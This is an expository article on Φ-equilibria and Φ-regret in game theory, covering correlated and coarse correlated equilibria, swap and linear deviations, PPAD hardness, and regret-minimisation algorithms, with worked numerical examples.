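# Φ-Regret and Φ-Equilibria: How the Set of Allowed Deviations Determines the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium

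## Games, correlated equilibrium and what it means to compute one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each make a choice and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. Its central notion is equilibrium, a way of playing from which no party gains by deviating alone. Kinds of equilibrium differ partly in which deviations must be unprofitable. Φ-equilibria are a family of equilibria that differ only in this set of deviations, written Φ (the Greek capital phi). Researchers in game theory and theoretical computer science want to know how long a computer needs to find a Φ-equilibrium, and how the answer changes as Φ grows. The question arose from a contrast between two older notions, Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium.

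### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions. The players choose their actions simultaneously. An action profile consists of one action for each player, and each player has a payoff function that assigns a number to every profile. Each player wants to maximize their expected payoff.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. A pure strategy is a single action played with certainty. In a Nash equilibrium, the players draw their actions independently from their mixed strategies, and no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

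Take the game of Chicken. Two drivers, Row and Column, race towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2 respectively. In the third, both randomise. Against an opponent who yields with probability q, the expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from daring. These are equal at q = 2/3, so when both drivers yield with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing. Each then has an expected payoff of 4⅔, and they crash with probability 1/9.

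### The mediator

Now suppose a trusted third party, the mediator, picks one of the three profiles without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only what that driver should do.

If the mediator tells Row to dare, then Column has been told to yield, and Row gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If the mediator tells Row to yield, two of the three profiles are possible, so Column is equally likely to yield or to dare. Obeying then gives Row an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Row therefore does best by obeying in both cases, and so does Column. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

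No lottery over the three Nash equilibria can match the drivers' combined expected payoff of 10 here, because their payoffs in those equilibria add up to 9, 9 and 9⅓. The improvement depends on the mediator telling each driver only their own recommendation. A driver who learned that both had been told to yield would dare instead, to get 7 rather than 6, so the recommendations would no longer be an equilibrium.

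A distribution with this property is a correlated equilibrium (CE). Write p for the distribution over profiles, u for a player's payoff function and s for the actions of everyone else. The condition is that for every player, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σₛ p(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

The example and its payoffs come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, which uses a slightly different but equivalent definition. It requires that no player can gain by applying a deviation, meaning any function from the recommended action to the action actually played. With two actions there are four deviations. Row's expected payoff is 5 from obeying, 4⅔ from always daring or always yielding, and 4⅓ from doing the opposite of the advice. A Φ-equilibrium requires only that no deviation in a chosen set Φ brings a gain.

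Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, had players base their choices on chance events that they partly observe, with no explicit mediator. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, retell one of the original examples, a two-player game in which each player has three actions. A device picks A, B or C at random. One player learns only whether it was A, and the other learns only whether it was C. Both players get 5, compared with 4⅔ in the best Nash equilibrium. The mediator later became standard because, whatever the players observe, a mediator who only recommends actions can produce the same distribution over outcomes.

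A correlated equilibrium can arise without anyone giving the players recommendations. Aumann proved in 1987 that if the players start from common prior beliefs, and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This is a reason to consider correlated equilibrium the natural concept for rational players. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so players learn nothing about the others' recommendations from their own.

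### What an algorithm receives and returns

To define finding an equilibrium as a computational problem, one must specify how the game is represented in the input and how the equilibrium is represented in the output. Both choices can change the problem's complexity.

The simplest way to describe a game to an algorithm is to list every payoff in a table. With 20 players and two actions each, the table has about a million profiles and 20 payoffs for each, or about 21 million numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, so an algorithm given the full table can inspect every profile and still run in polynomial time. Many games have a much shorter description. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) makes heavy use of graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends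 only on their own action and those of a few neighbours. If each of the 20 players has three neighbours, 16 numbers per player are enough, or 320 in all.

Sequential games have a different compact representation, the extensive form, which is a tree of moves, possibly with hidden information. A pure strategy fixes an action at every point where the player might have to decide. Fifty such points with two options each give 2⁵⁰ pure strategies, over a quadrillion, even though a laptop can easily store the tree. Here the number N of pure strategies is exponential in the number d of coordinates that describe a strategy, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N, which is fast when the game is given as a payoff table, is impractical for large trees.

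The output can also be too large to write down, because a correlated equilibrium is a distribution over profiles and there may be far too many profiles. If only a few have positive probability, an algorithm can list just those. It can also return a procedure that samples a profile on demand, or a mixture of a few product distributions, in each of which the players randomise independently. Such a mixture has a short description even when it gives positive probability to exponentially many profiles.

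Short lists do exist for game trees. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, show that a tree with L end points always has an exact correlated equilibrium on at most 1 + L(L − 1) profiles, provided that no player forgets what they knew or did. This does not guarantee that the list can be found quickly. The format also matters for negative results, because even if no fast algorithm can write the list, a fast algorithm might still sample from an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, therefore extend some of their hardness results from lists to samplers.

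Finding an equilibrium is a different problem from deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold, and an algorithm for the first may not help with the second.

### Exact and approximate solutions

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Some such slack is unavoidable when computing Nash equilibria. Nash gave three-player games with rational payoffs in which every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so no exact equilibrium can be written in fractions. Correlated equilibria avoid this problem because the conditions on p are linear, so rational payoffs guarantee a rational solution.

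In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that an approximate Nash equilibrium may still be far from any exact one.

Many results in this area differ in how the running time grows as ε shrinks, and three claims that sound alike describe very different running times. The table gives illustrative step counts for d = 100.

| Running time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.000001 |
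|---|---|---|---|
| d · log₂(1/ε) | 330 | 660 | 2,000 |
| d / ε | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| d^(1/ε) | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10^2,000,000 |

The running time in the top row is polynomial in log(1/ε), so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about as much additional computation as the last. In the middle row it is polynomial in 1/ε, so each further digit multiplies the running time by a constant factor. An algorithm of this kind is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS. In the bottom row the running time is polynomial in d only for fixed ε, which is all that the definition of a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, requires. A PTAS can be a theoretical achievement and still be unusable at an accuracy of one per cent.

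An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) can often be used to find an exact equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues compute a threshold such that, if there is an ε-correlated equilibrium on a short list of profiles and ε is below the threshold, an exact equilibrium must exist on the same list. The threshold is exponentially small but has only polynomially many digits, so a method from the top row can reach it in polynomial time, while one from the middle row cannot.

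### PPAD and the difficulty of Nash equilibrium

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, which ties it to thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. This approach doesn't fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because NP-complete problems seem to be hard because a solution may not exist, and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium does.

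Nash's proof rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function f from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a point x with f(x) = x. The theorem guarantees that this point exists but does not give its location. For a function on a square, one can search for an approximate fixed point by cutting the square into tiny triangles, colouring each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which f moves it, and looking for a triangle with all three colours. In such a triangle, f moves three neighbouring points in conflicting directions. Since f is continuous, it can hardly be moving them, so they are approximate fixed points.

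A walk that finds such a triangle starts at the border and keeps crossing edges that have one red and one yellow end. Every triangle has at most one way in and one way out, so the walk never branches or revisits a triangle. The colouring rules on the border keep it from leaving the square, so it must stop, and it can only stop in a triangle with three colours. The walk can be very long, because the number of triangles grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy.

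PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s, contains every search problem that can be recast as the following task: given one end of a line in a huge directed graph, and a short program that computes any node's neighbours, find another end. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. The evidence against one is decades of failed attempts and a proof that any method that treats the function as a black box needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

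Nash's argument places equilibrium computation inside PPAD, because it builds a function that shifts each player towards better replies and whose fixed points are the equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard. They used the probabilities of three players with two actions each to represent a point in a cube, then added players whose payoffs force their own probabilities to carry out, step by step, the arithmetic that computes f. The game is in equilibrium only when the point is a fixed point of f. Finally, they reduced this many-player game to one with three players.

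The two-player case looked easier, because two-player games with rational payoffs have rational equilibria, and people conjectured that it had a polynomial-time algorithm. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this case is PPAD-complete too. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that with n actions per player the problem remains PPAD-complete at accuracy n^(−c) for any c > 0, so it has no FPTAS unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

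Accepting a coarser approximation makes the problem easier only in some cases. In polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is a sum over two-player games with neighbours, the problem is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/12, even with two actions each and at most three neighbours. This theorem dates from 2024, and *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) builds on it. With two players and a fixed ε, an algorithm solves the problem in n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Ruling out a much faster algorithm requires a stronger assumption than the hardness of PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) states this assumption for a family of polymatrix games, where finding even a rough equilibrium should take time nearly exponential in the number of players. The assumption is less safe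 than it was, because Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported in October that OpenAI's models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the corresponding assumption about logical satisfiability. A fast enough satisfiability algorithm would also refute the PPAD version, since finding the end of a line can be written as a satisfiability problem.

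The complexity of computing an equilibrium matters to economists because they use equilibrium to predict behaviour. Daskalakis and colleagues write that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, a market probably can't either.

For a game given as a payoff table, a linear program finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, because the equilibrium conditions are linear in p, the joint distribution over the players' actions. Nash equilibrium also requires p to be a product of independent distributions, which makes the conditions nonlinear. In Chicken, using a fair coin flip to choose which driver dares while the other swerves gives a correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium because no pair of independent strategies produces that distribution.

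But the linear program has a variable for every strategy profile, so it is efficient only for games given as tables. In a game tree, a player with N pure strategies has N^N possible deviations, where N is itself exponential in d, and in a correlated equilibrium none of these deviations can be profitable. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden posed the complexity of this case as an open problem in 2008. Considering fewer deviations gives the algorithm a weaker condition to satisfy, but it also gives the players a weaker guarantee. The question is how many deviations a definition can include before finding an equilibrium becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

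## The family of Φ-equilibria

The exact definition of a Φ-equilibrium gives each player their own set of deviations.

For each player i, let X_i be the set of strategies and Φ_i a set of functions from X_i to itself. Let p be a distribution over strategy profiles, and split a profile x into x_i, player i's own strategy, and x_−i, the strategies of everyone else. Then p is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium if, for every player i and every φ in Φ_i,

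E[u_i(φ(x_i), x_−i) − u_i(x)] ≤ ε,

where E is the expected value when the mediator draws x from p. The expression in brackets is player i's gain from playing φ(x_i) on being told x_i, while all the others obey. An exact Φ-equilibrium has ε = 0.

Each deviation adds one inequality, so enlarging Φ can only remove distributions from the set of equilibria, for any ε. The inequalities are linear in p, so any mixture of two Φ-equilibria is also a Φ-equilibrium. In a finite game, the set is never empty because it contains every Nash equilibrium.

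*A General Class of No-Regret Learning Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* (Greenwald and Jafari, 2003) defined this family for games with finitely many actions. *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* (Stoltz and Lugosi, preprint 2005, journal version 2007) extended the approach to convex and compact strategy sets. Both papers study these equilibria through learning in repeated games, where the corresponding quantity is Φ-regret, the average gain a player missed by not applying the best φ in Φ throughout.

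### Constant deviations

The simplest interesting choice of Φ contains only the constant functions, each of which maps every recommendation to a single strategy. The resulting Φ-equilibrium is the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978. Here a player must decide, before hearing the recommendation, whether to obey the mediator or play some fixed strategy.

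That makes the concept harder to justify as a prediction. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026) point out in the tutorial *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* that some applications would need a binding mechanism to stop players from deviating after they hear the recommendation. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, considers the concept unnatural in many situations for the same reason.

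When each player has two actions, every exact CCE is also a correlated equilibrium, so it makes no difference whether players choose their deviations before or after seeing the mediator's advice. In Chicken, "always dare" changes Row's behaviour only when the mediator says to yield, so it is the same deviation as "dare when told to yield". Likewise, "always yield" is the same as "yield when told to dare". The only other deviation is to always do the opposite of the advice, and its gain is the sum of the gains from always daring and always yielding. Neither of those gains is positive in an exact CCE, so their sum isn't either. The two concepts can differ only if some player has at least three actions.

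Consider a symmetric game with three actions, in which Row's payoffs are as follows:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row plays B** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Row's payoff from A is exactly 1 higher than from C whatever Column does, so A strictly dominates C. Suppose the mediator recommends (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C), each with probability 1/3. Row's expected payoff from obeying is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The next table shows how much each recommendation contributes to the gain from several deviations.

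| Deviation | When told A | When told B | When told C | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Always B | −2/3 | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Always C | −1/3 | −1 | 0 | −4/3 |
| C becomes A | 0 | 0 | +1/3 | +1/3 |

No constant deviation is profitable, so the distribution is a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because Row gains 1/3 by playing A when told C. "Always A" includes this change but also makes Row play A when Column plays B, which loses twice as much. A correlated equilibrium never puts positive probability on a strictly dominated action, since the player could replace that action with the one that dominates it and leave the rest of their play unchanged.

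A CCE can even consist entirely of dominated actions, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*. They start from a coordination game and add a slightly worse copy of each action. For example, suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise, and using the worse copy of a letter lowers a player's payoff by c. A mediator tosses a coin to pick the letter and recommends its worse copy to both players. Each gets 1 − c by obeying. A player who commits to the original A matches the other only half of the time and gets 1/2. So for any c up to 1/2 this is a CCE, although both players would do better to use the original of the recommended letter.

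Such examples don't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Take any CCE of such a game and let v be Row's expected payoff. Row has no profitable constant deviation, so no action gives Row an expected payoff above v against the overall frequencies of Column's actions. Column has none either, so no action of Column's holds Row's expected payoff below v against the frequencies of Row's actions. The players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if they randomise independently with these frequencies. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this fact to explain why simple learning rules find Nash equilibria in zero-sum games, even though the same rules guarantee very little in other games.

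### Changing one action or many

A swap deviation can be any function from strategies to strategies. An internal deviation replaces one action a with another action b, such as C with A, and leaves the other recommendations unchanged. A player with N actions has N(N − 1) internal deviations and N^N swap deviations. For ten actions, that is 90 internal deviations and ten billion swap deviations.

The 90 deviations are enough to test for an exact correlated equilibrium. If g(a, b) is the gain from playing b whenever the recommendation is a, the inequalities that defined a correlated equilibrium in the previous section require that no g(a, b) be positive.

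A swap deviation φ responds to each recommendation separately, so its total gain is the sum of g(a, φ(a)) over all actions a. If no internal deviation is profitable, no term in this sum is positive, so no swap deviation is profitable either. The converse holds because every internal deviation is a swap deviation. The two sets of deviations therefore define the same set of exact equilibria.

In an approximate equilibrium, a swap can gain more than any single internal deviation. If each g(a, b) is at most ε, a swap can gain up to ε from each of the N recommendations, or Nε in total. *Computational Rationalization* (2013) states this bound and uses it to work with internal deviations instead of the much larger set of swaps. A version of the coordination game with n letters shows that such a gap can occur. If the mediator picks a letter at random and recommends its worse copy, correcting one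 letter gains c/n, while correcting all of them gains c.

For a game given as a payoff table, the factor N matters little, because an algorithm that needs a swap gain of at most ε can aim for an internal gain of at most ε/N with a polynomial increase in running time. But when N is exponential, as Fujii explains, the internal version of approximate equilibrium is a very weak requirement. Suppose the mediator ignores the payoffs and draws every profile with equal probability. Any particular strategy then comes up with probability 1/N, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, changing the response to it gains at most 1/N. For the player in the previous section with fifty binary decisions, N is 2⁵⁰, so the gain is below 10⁻¹⁵ in every game.

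Uniform play can still be very poor. Suppose a player's payoff is 1 for answering "yes" at the first of the fifty decisions and 0 for answering "no". Uniform recommendations give an average payoff of 1/2, and a constant deviation to any strategy that begins with "yes" gives 1. An approximate correlated equilibrium under the internal definition with an error of 10⁻¹⁵ may therefore fail to be an approximate CCE with an error of 0.4. This is consistent with the rule that a larger Φ gives fewer equilibria, because the set of internal deviations does not contain constant deviations, which change several responses at once when there are more than two strategies.

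The internal definition also makes the computational problem trivial when every player has roughly N strategies. Uniform play is a solution when ε is above 1/N, and when ε is below 1/N, an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε has enough time to go through all N strategies, so a standard method works. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, also consider the internal definition problematic for large strategy sets. Results about approximate correlated equilibria in game trees are meaningful only with swap deviations.

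The terminology is inconsistent. Some authors use "approximate correlated equilibrium" for the internal version and "approximate rule correlated equilibrium" for the swap version, while others use the first name for the swap version. Peng and Rubinstein trace some of the confusion in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023). Authors usually credit internal regret to a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, but the term does not appear there, and the quantity defined there is almost identical to what is now called swap regret.

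### Linear deviations and the simplex

A mixed strategy over N actions is a list of N probabilities, and the set of all such strategies is called a simplex. For three actions, it is a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner. A deviation that acts on pure strategies also acts on mixed ones. For example, "C becomes A" moves the probability on C to A. This operation is linear, which raises the question of whether the other linear maps from the simplex to itself would give players any new way to gain.

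They would not. Any linear map has the form φ(x) = Mx for some matrix M, and column a of M is the point to which φ sends the corner for action a. That point lies in the simplex, so each column is a probability distribution. Matrices with this property are called stochastic, and conversely every stochastic matrix maps the simplex into itself. Adding a constant vector to the map brings nothing new, because the coordinates of x add up to 1 and the constant can be absorbed into M. In the three-action game, "C becomes A" and "always A" correspond to these two matrices:

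| | C becomes A: column A | column B | column C | Always A: column A | column B | column C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a normal-form game, a linear deviation is a stochastic matrix M, and a swap deviation is a stochastic matrix with a single 1 in each column. Every M is an average of swaps, because drawing a replacement for each action from the distribution in its column gives a random swap whose expectation is M. Since payoffs are linear in a player's own mixed strategy, the gain from M is the same average of the gains from those swaps, so it can't exceed the gain from the best swap. Linear and swap deviations therefore define the same ε-equilibria in normal-form games for every ε.

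It also explains why the strongest learning guarantee in Greenwald and Jafari's class leads to correlated equilibrium, a result they called perhaps surprising. None of their learning rules therefore has to end in a Nash equilibrium. The 2003 framework covered only linear maps of the simplex, as *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) notes, so no deviation in it could be stronger than a swap.

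The argument needs the freedom to send each corner of the strategy set anywhere, independently of the others. A simplex allows this, but a square does not. Let a player have two binary decisions, and let x = (x₁, x₂) give the probability of "yes" at each. The corners of the square are the four pure strategies, and any linear map φ (with or without a constant term) must satisfy

φ(1, 1) = φ(1, 0) + φ(0, 1) − φ(0, 0).

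The images of three corners under a linear deviation determine the image of the fourth. The deviation that turns "yes, yes" into "no, no" and leaves the other three strategies alone is therefore not linear. Given the other three images, linearity would require it to send "yes, yes" to (1, 1), but it sends it to (0, 0).

The gap between linear and swap deviations grows quickly with the number of decisions. With fifty decisions, a linear map has 50 × 51 = 2,550 coefficients, whereas a swap deviation can choose a separate image for each of the 2⁵⁰ corners. Zhang and colleagues describe the restriction to linear maps in such games by what a player may ask the mediator before acting at a decision point. A player with linear deviations may ask for the recommendation at one decision point of their choice, while a player with all swap deviations may ask for every recommendation.

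Whether a deviation is linear thus depends on the coordinates that describe the strategies. Rewriting the same game as a payoff table with 2⁵⁰ rows for this player would turn the strategy set into a simplex with 2⁵⁰ corners and make every swap linear again. In the compact description, the linear deviations define a weaker concept, the linear correlated equilibrium (LCE). *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) relates the LCE to other equilibrium concepts. In game trees, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium lies between the CCE and the LCE, and polynomial deviations of increasing degree fill the range between linear deviations and all swaps.

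### Deviations that act on mixed strategies

So far the mediator has recommended pure strategies. The definition also allows X_i to be the set of mixed strategies. Then p is a distribution over profiles of mixed strategies, and φ can depend on the mixture itself, which may give a player more information than a pure recommendation.

Suppose Row and Column each get 1 for choosing the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. The mediator tosses a fair coin. On heads, Column is to play A and Row is to play A with probability 3/4. On tails, Column is to play B and Row is to play A with probability 1/4. Row therefore matches Column with probability 3/4. If the mediator draws Row's action privately and tells Row only the result, Row's best choice is to obey, because Column plays A with probability 3/4 when Row is told to play A. The outcome is a correlated equilibrium.

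If the mediator instead gives Row the mixed strategy, Row can tell from it how the coin landed and match Column every time, a gain of 1/4. This deviation sends a probability of 3/4 to 1 and a probability of 1/4 to 0. No linear map of the simplex does this, because the line through those two points falls below 0 at one end of the interval from 0 to 1 and rises above 1 at the other. The distribution is therefore a Φ-equilibrium for all linear deviations on mixed strategies, but not for all functions on them.

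Piliouras and colleagues study the demanding end of this scale, where Φ contains every measurable function from the simplex to itself, which excludes only pathological cases. They call the corresponding regret strong swap regret. They prove that replicator dynamics, a simple process from evolutionary biology, brings average strong swap regret to zero in almost all two-player games with two actions each. Under replicator dynamics, an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better than average the action does. They also show that other rules can leave no gain from constant deviations in such games and yet have unbounded strong swap regret. In two-action games, constant deviations and ordinary swaps define the same exact equilibria, so the extra strength must come from deviations that respond to the mixture.

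A function on the corners of a simplex has one natural extension to the interior, because each mixed strategy is an average of corners in exactly one way. On other strategy sets, a point can be an average of corners in many ways, and the extension depends on which average is used. Take the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), and again the deviation that turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and fixes the other corners. If the centre stands for an even chance of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the deviation moves it to (0, 0). If it stands for an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the deviation leaves it where it is. If it stands for an independent fair coin toss for each coordinate, the deviation moves it to (1/4, 1/4).

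Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore make the choice of how to write a point as an average of pure strategies part of the definition. One option is to randomise independently at each decision point, which is how game theorists normally interpret a point like (1/2, 1/2). This can spread the probability over exponentially many pure strategies. Another is to use an algorithm that writes the point as an average of at most d pure strategies. The choice doesn't matter for most questions about game trees, because distributions over pure strategies with the same average give the same expected payoffs. But when Φ contains nonlinear deviations, two such distributions can differ in whether a player gains by deviating.

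## Φ-regret and how it is minimised

A mediator who knows everyone's payoffs can choose a distribution that is a Φ-equilibrium. Players can also reach a Φ-equilibrium without a mediator, by playing the game many times and adjusting to their own past payoffs. Theorists analyse this process one player at a time and assume nothing about how the others behave.

### The learning protocol

A learner plays for T rounds. In round t it chooses a strategy xₜ from a convex and compact set X, such as the simplex. The environment then reveals a payoff vector vₜ, and the learner receives the dot product vₜ · xₜ. In a normal-form game, vₜ lists each action's expected payoff against the strategies the other players used in that round.

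The environment may choose vₜ in any way, even in reaction to the learner's past play, so no algorithm can promise a high total payoff. It can only promise that the learner would not have done much better by changing its own play in some consistent way. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), picture a client who complains that an investment algorithm should have bought Microsoft every time it bought IBM. Φ-regret measures the most justified complaint of this kind, when the client may propose any deviation in Φ:

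Φ-regret = max over φ in Φ of (1/T) Σₜ vₜ · (φ(xₜ) − xₜ).

Many papers report total regret, without the factor 1/T. A total regret of √T is an average regret of 1/√T. An algorithm has "no Φ-regret" if its average Φ-regret goes to zero as T grows, whatever the environment does.

When Φ contains only constant deviations, the quantity is external regret, the ordinary regret of most textbooks. The tutorial by Anagnostides and colleagues has an example of how little it can guarantee. Three actions take turns at paying 1, while the other two pay 0:

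| Round | Action that pays 1 | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | C | C |
| 2, 5, 8, … | B | A |
| 3, 6, 9, … | A | B |

The learner earns 1/3 per round. Each fixed action also earns 1/3, so the external regret is zero. But if the learner had played B whenever it played A, and A whenever it played B, it would have earned 1 in every round. The swap regret is therefore 2/3 per round, however long play continues.

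### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose every player in a game uses a learning algorithm, and after T rounds no player has Φ-regret above ε. If a mediator picks one of the T rounds at random and recommends to each player the strategy they used in that round, the resulting distribution of recommendations is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium.

To see why, fix a player with payoff function u, and write yₜ for the strategies of everyone else in round t. Payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy, so u(x, yₜ) = vₜ · x for every x. The player's expected gain from a deviation φ is then

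(1/T) Σₜ [u(φ(xₜ), yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)] = (1/T) Σₜ vₜ · (φ(xₜ) − xₜ) ≤ ε,

because the right-hand sum is the one that Φ-regret maximises. The same holds for every player, and that is the whole proof.

The output is a mixture of T product distributions, one per round, so it has a short description, and its correlation comes entirely from mixing the rounds. The learning rules are called uncoupled because each player needs only their own payoff vectors, not the other players' payoffs. The theorem concerns the whole history of play, and the strategies in the last round may be far from an equilibrium.

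### Playing a fixed point

Algorithms for minimising external regret go back to the 1950s. A standard one is multiplicative weights, which gives each of N actions a probability proportional to exp(η · its total payoff so far), where η is a small step size. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its total external regret over T rounds is of order √(T log N).

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, showed how to turn an algorithm for external regret into one for Φ-regret. The idea is to treat the deviations themselves as strategies. An inner algorithm, an ordinary regret minimiser whose strategy set is Φ, runs inside the learner. Each round has four steps:

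1. The inner algorithm proposes a deviation φₜ.
2. The learner finds a fixed point of φₜ, a strategy xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ, and plays it.
3. The environment reveals vₜ, and the learner earns vₜ · xₜ.
4. The learner reports back to the inner algorithm that each φ in Φ would have earned vₜ · φ(xₜ).

Now compare the learner with any fixed deviation φ. Since xₜ = φₜ(xₜ),

Σₜ vₜ · φ(xₜ) − Σₜ vₜ · xₜ = Σₜ vₜ · φ(xₜ) − Σₜ vₜ · φₜ(xₜ).

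The left side is the total gain the learner missed by not applying φ. The right side is the total gain the inner algorithm missed by proposing φ₁, φ₂ and so on instead of φ in every round. The two sides are equal for every φ, so their maxima over φ are equal, and the learner's Φ-regret equals the inner algorithm's external regret.

If the learner plays a fixed point of φₜ, applying φₜ leaves its strategy unchanged, so the two payoffs are equal. Once xₜ is fixed, vₜ · φ(xₜ) is linear in φ, even if φ is a highly nonlinear function of x, so the inner algorithm faces a standard linear problem. The fixed points can be approximate. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of 1/√t in round t, which adds only an amount of order √T to the total regret.

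The reduction leaves two tasks, finding fixed points and running a regret minimiser over Φ, which is usually a much more complicated set than X. The difficulty of the second task depends heavily on how Φ is represented. A similar algorithm in Hazan and Kale's *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms, and Convergence* (2007) runs in time polynomial in the number of corners of Φ. When Φ is the set of linear maps from a d-dimensional cube into itself, Gordon and colleagues count (2d)^d corners. For d = 10 that is about ten trillion, although a 10 × 10 matrix with 100 entries completely describes each map.

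### One learner per action

Both tasks are easy on the simplex. Linear deviations are as powerful there as all swaps, and each is a stochastic matrix whose N columns the learner can choose independently, so the inner algorithm splits into N copies of an ordinary regret minimiser, one per action. Blum and Mansour found this algorithm before the general reduction existed.

Take two actions, A and B. Copy A, which handles the question of what to play in place of A, currently proposes the distribution (0.9, 0.1), and copy B proposes (0.3, 0.7). Written as rows, they form the matrix

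| | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy A** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Copy B** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The learner looks for a distribution p that this matrix leaves unchanged, called the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. The probability that moves from A to B must equal the probability that moves from B to A, so 0.1 · p(A) = 0.3 · p(B). This gives p = (0.75, 0.25), so the learner plays A with probability 0.75. It could instead pick copy A with probability 0.75 or copy B with probability 0.25 and let that copy choose the action, because the overall chance of playing A would still be 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.75.

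Suppose action A now has payoff 0 and action B has payoff 1, so the learner's expected payoff is 0.25. The learner scales the payoff vector (0, 1) by the probability of each copy's action and passes the result to that copy, so copy A receives (0, 0.75) and copy B receives (0, 0.25). With these scaled payoffs, copy A's expected payoff is 0.1 · 0.75 = 0.075 and copy B's is 0.7 · 0.25 = 0.175, which add up to the learner's 0.25. If the copies update by multiplicative weights with a step size of 1, copy A moves to about (0.81, 0.19) and copy B to about (0.25, 0.75), and the learner plays A with probability 0.57 in the next round.

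The swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. Because the payoffs are scaled, a copy whose action the learner rarely plays receives only tiny payoffs and can't build up much regret. If Wₐ is the total probability that the learner has given to action a over all rounds, copy a has regret of order √(Wₐ log N). The Wₐ add up to T, and the worst case is when they all equal T/N, which gives a bound of order √(TN log N) on the swap regret. Adding N regrets of order √(T log N) would give the weaker bound N√(T log N).

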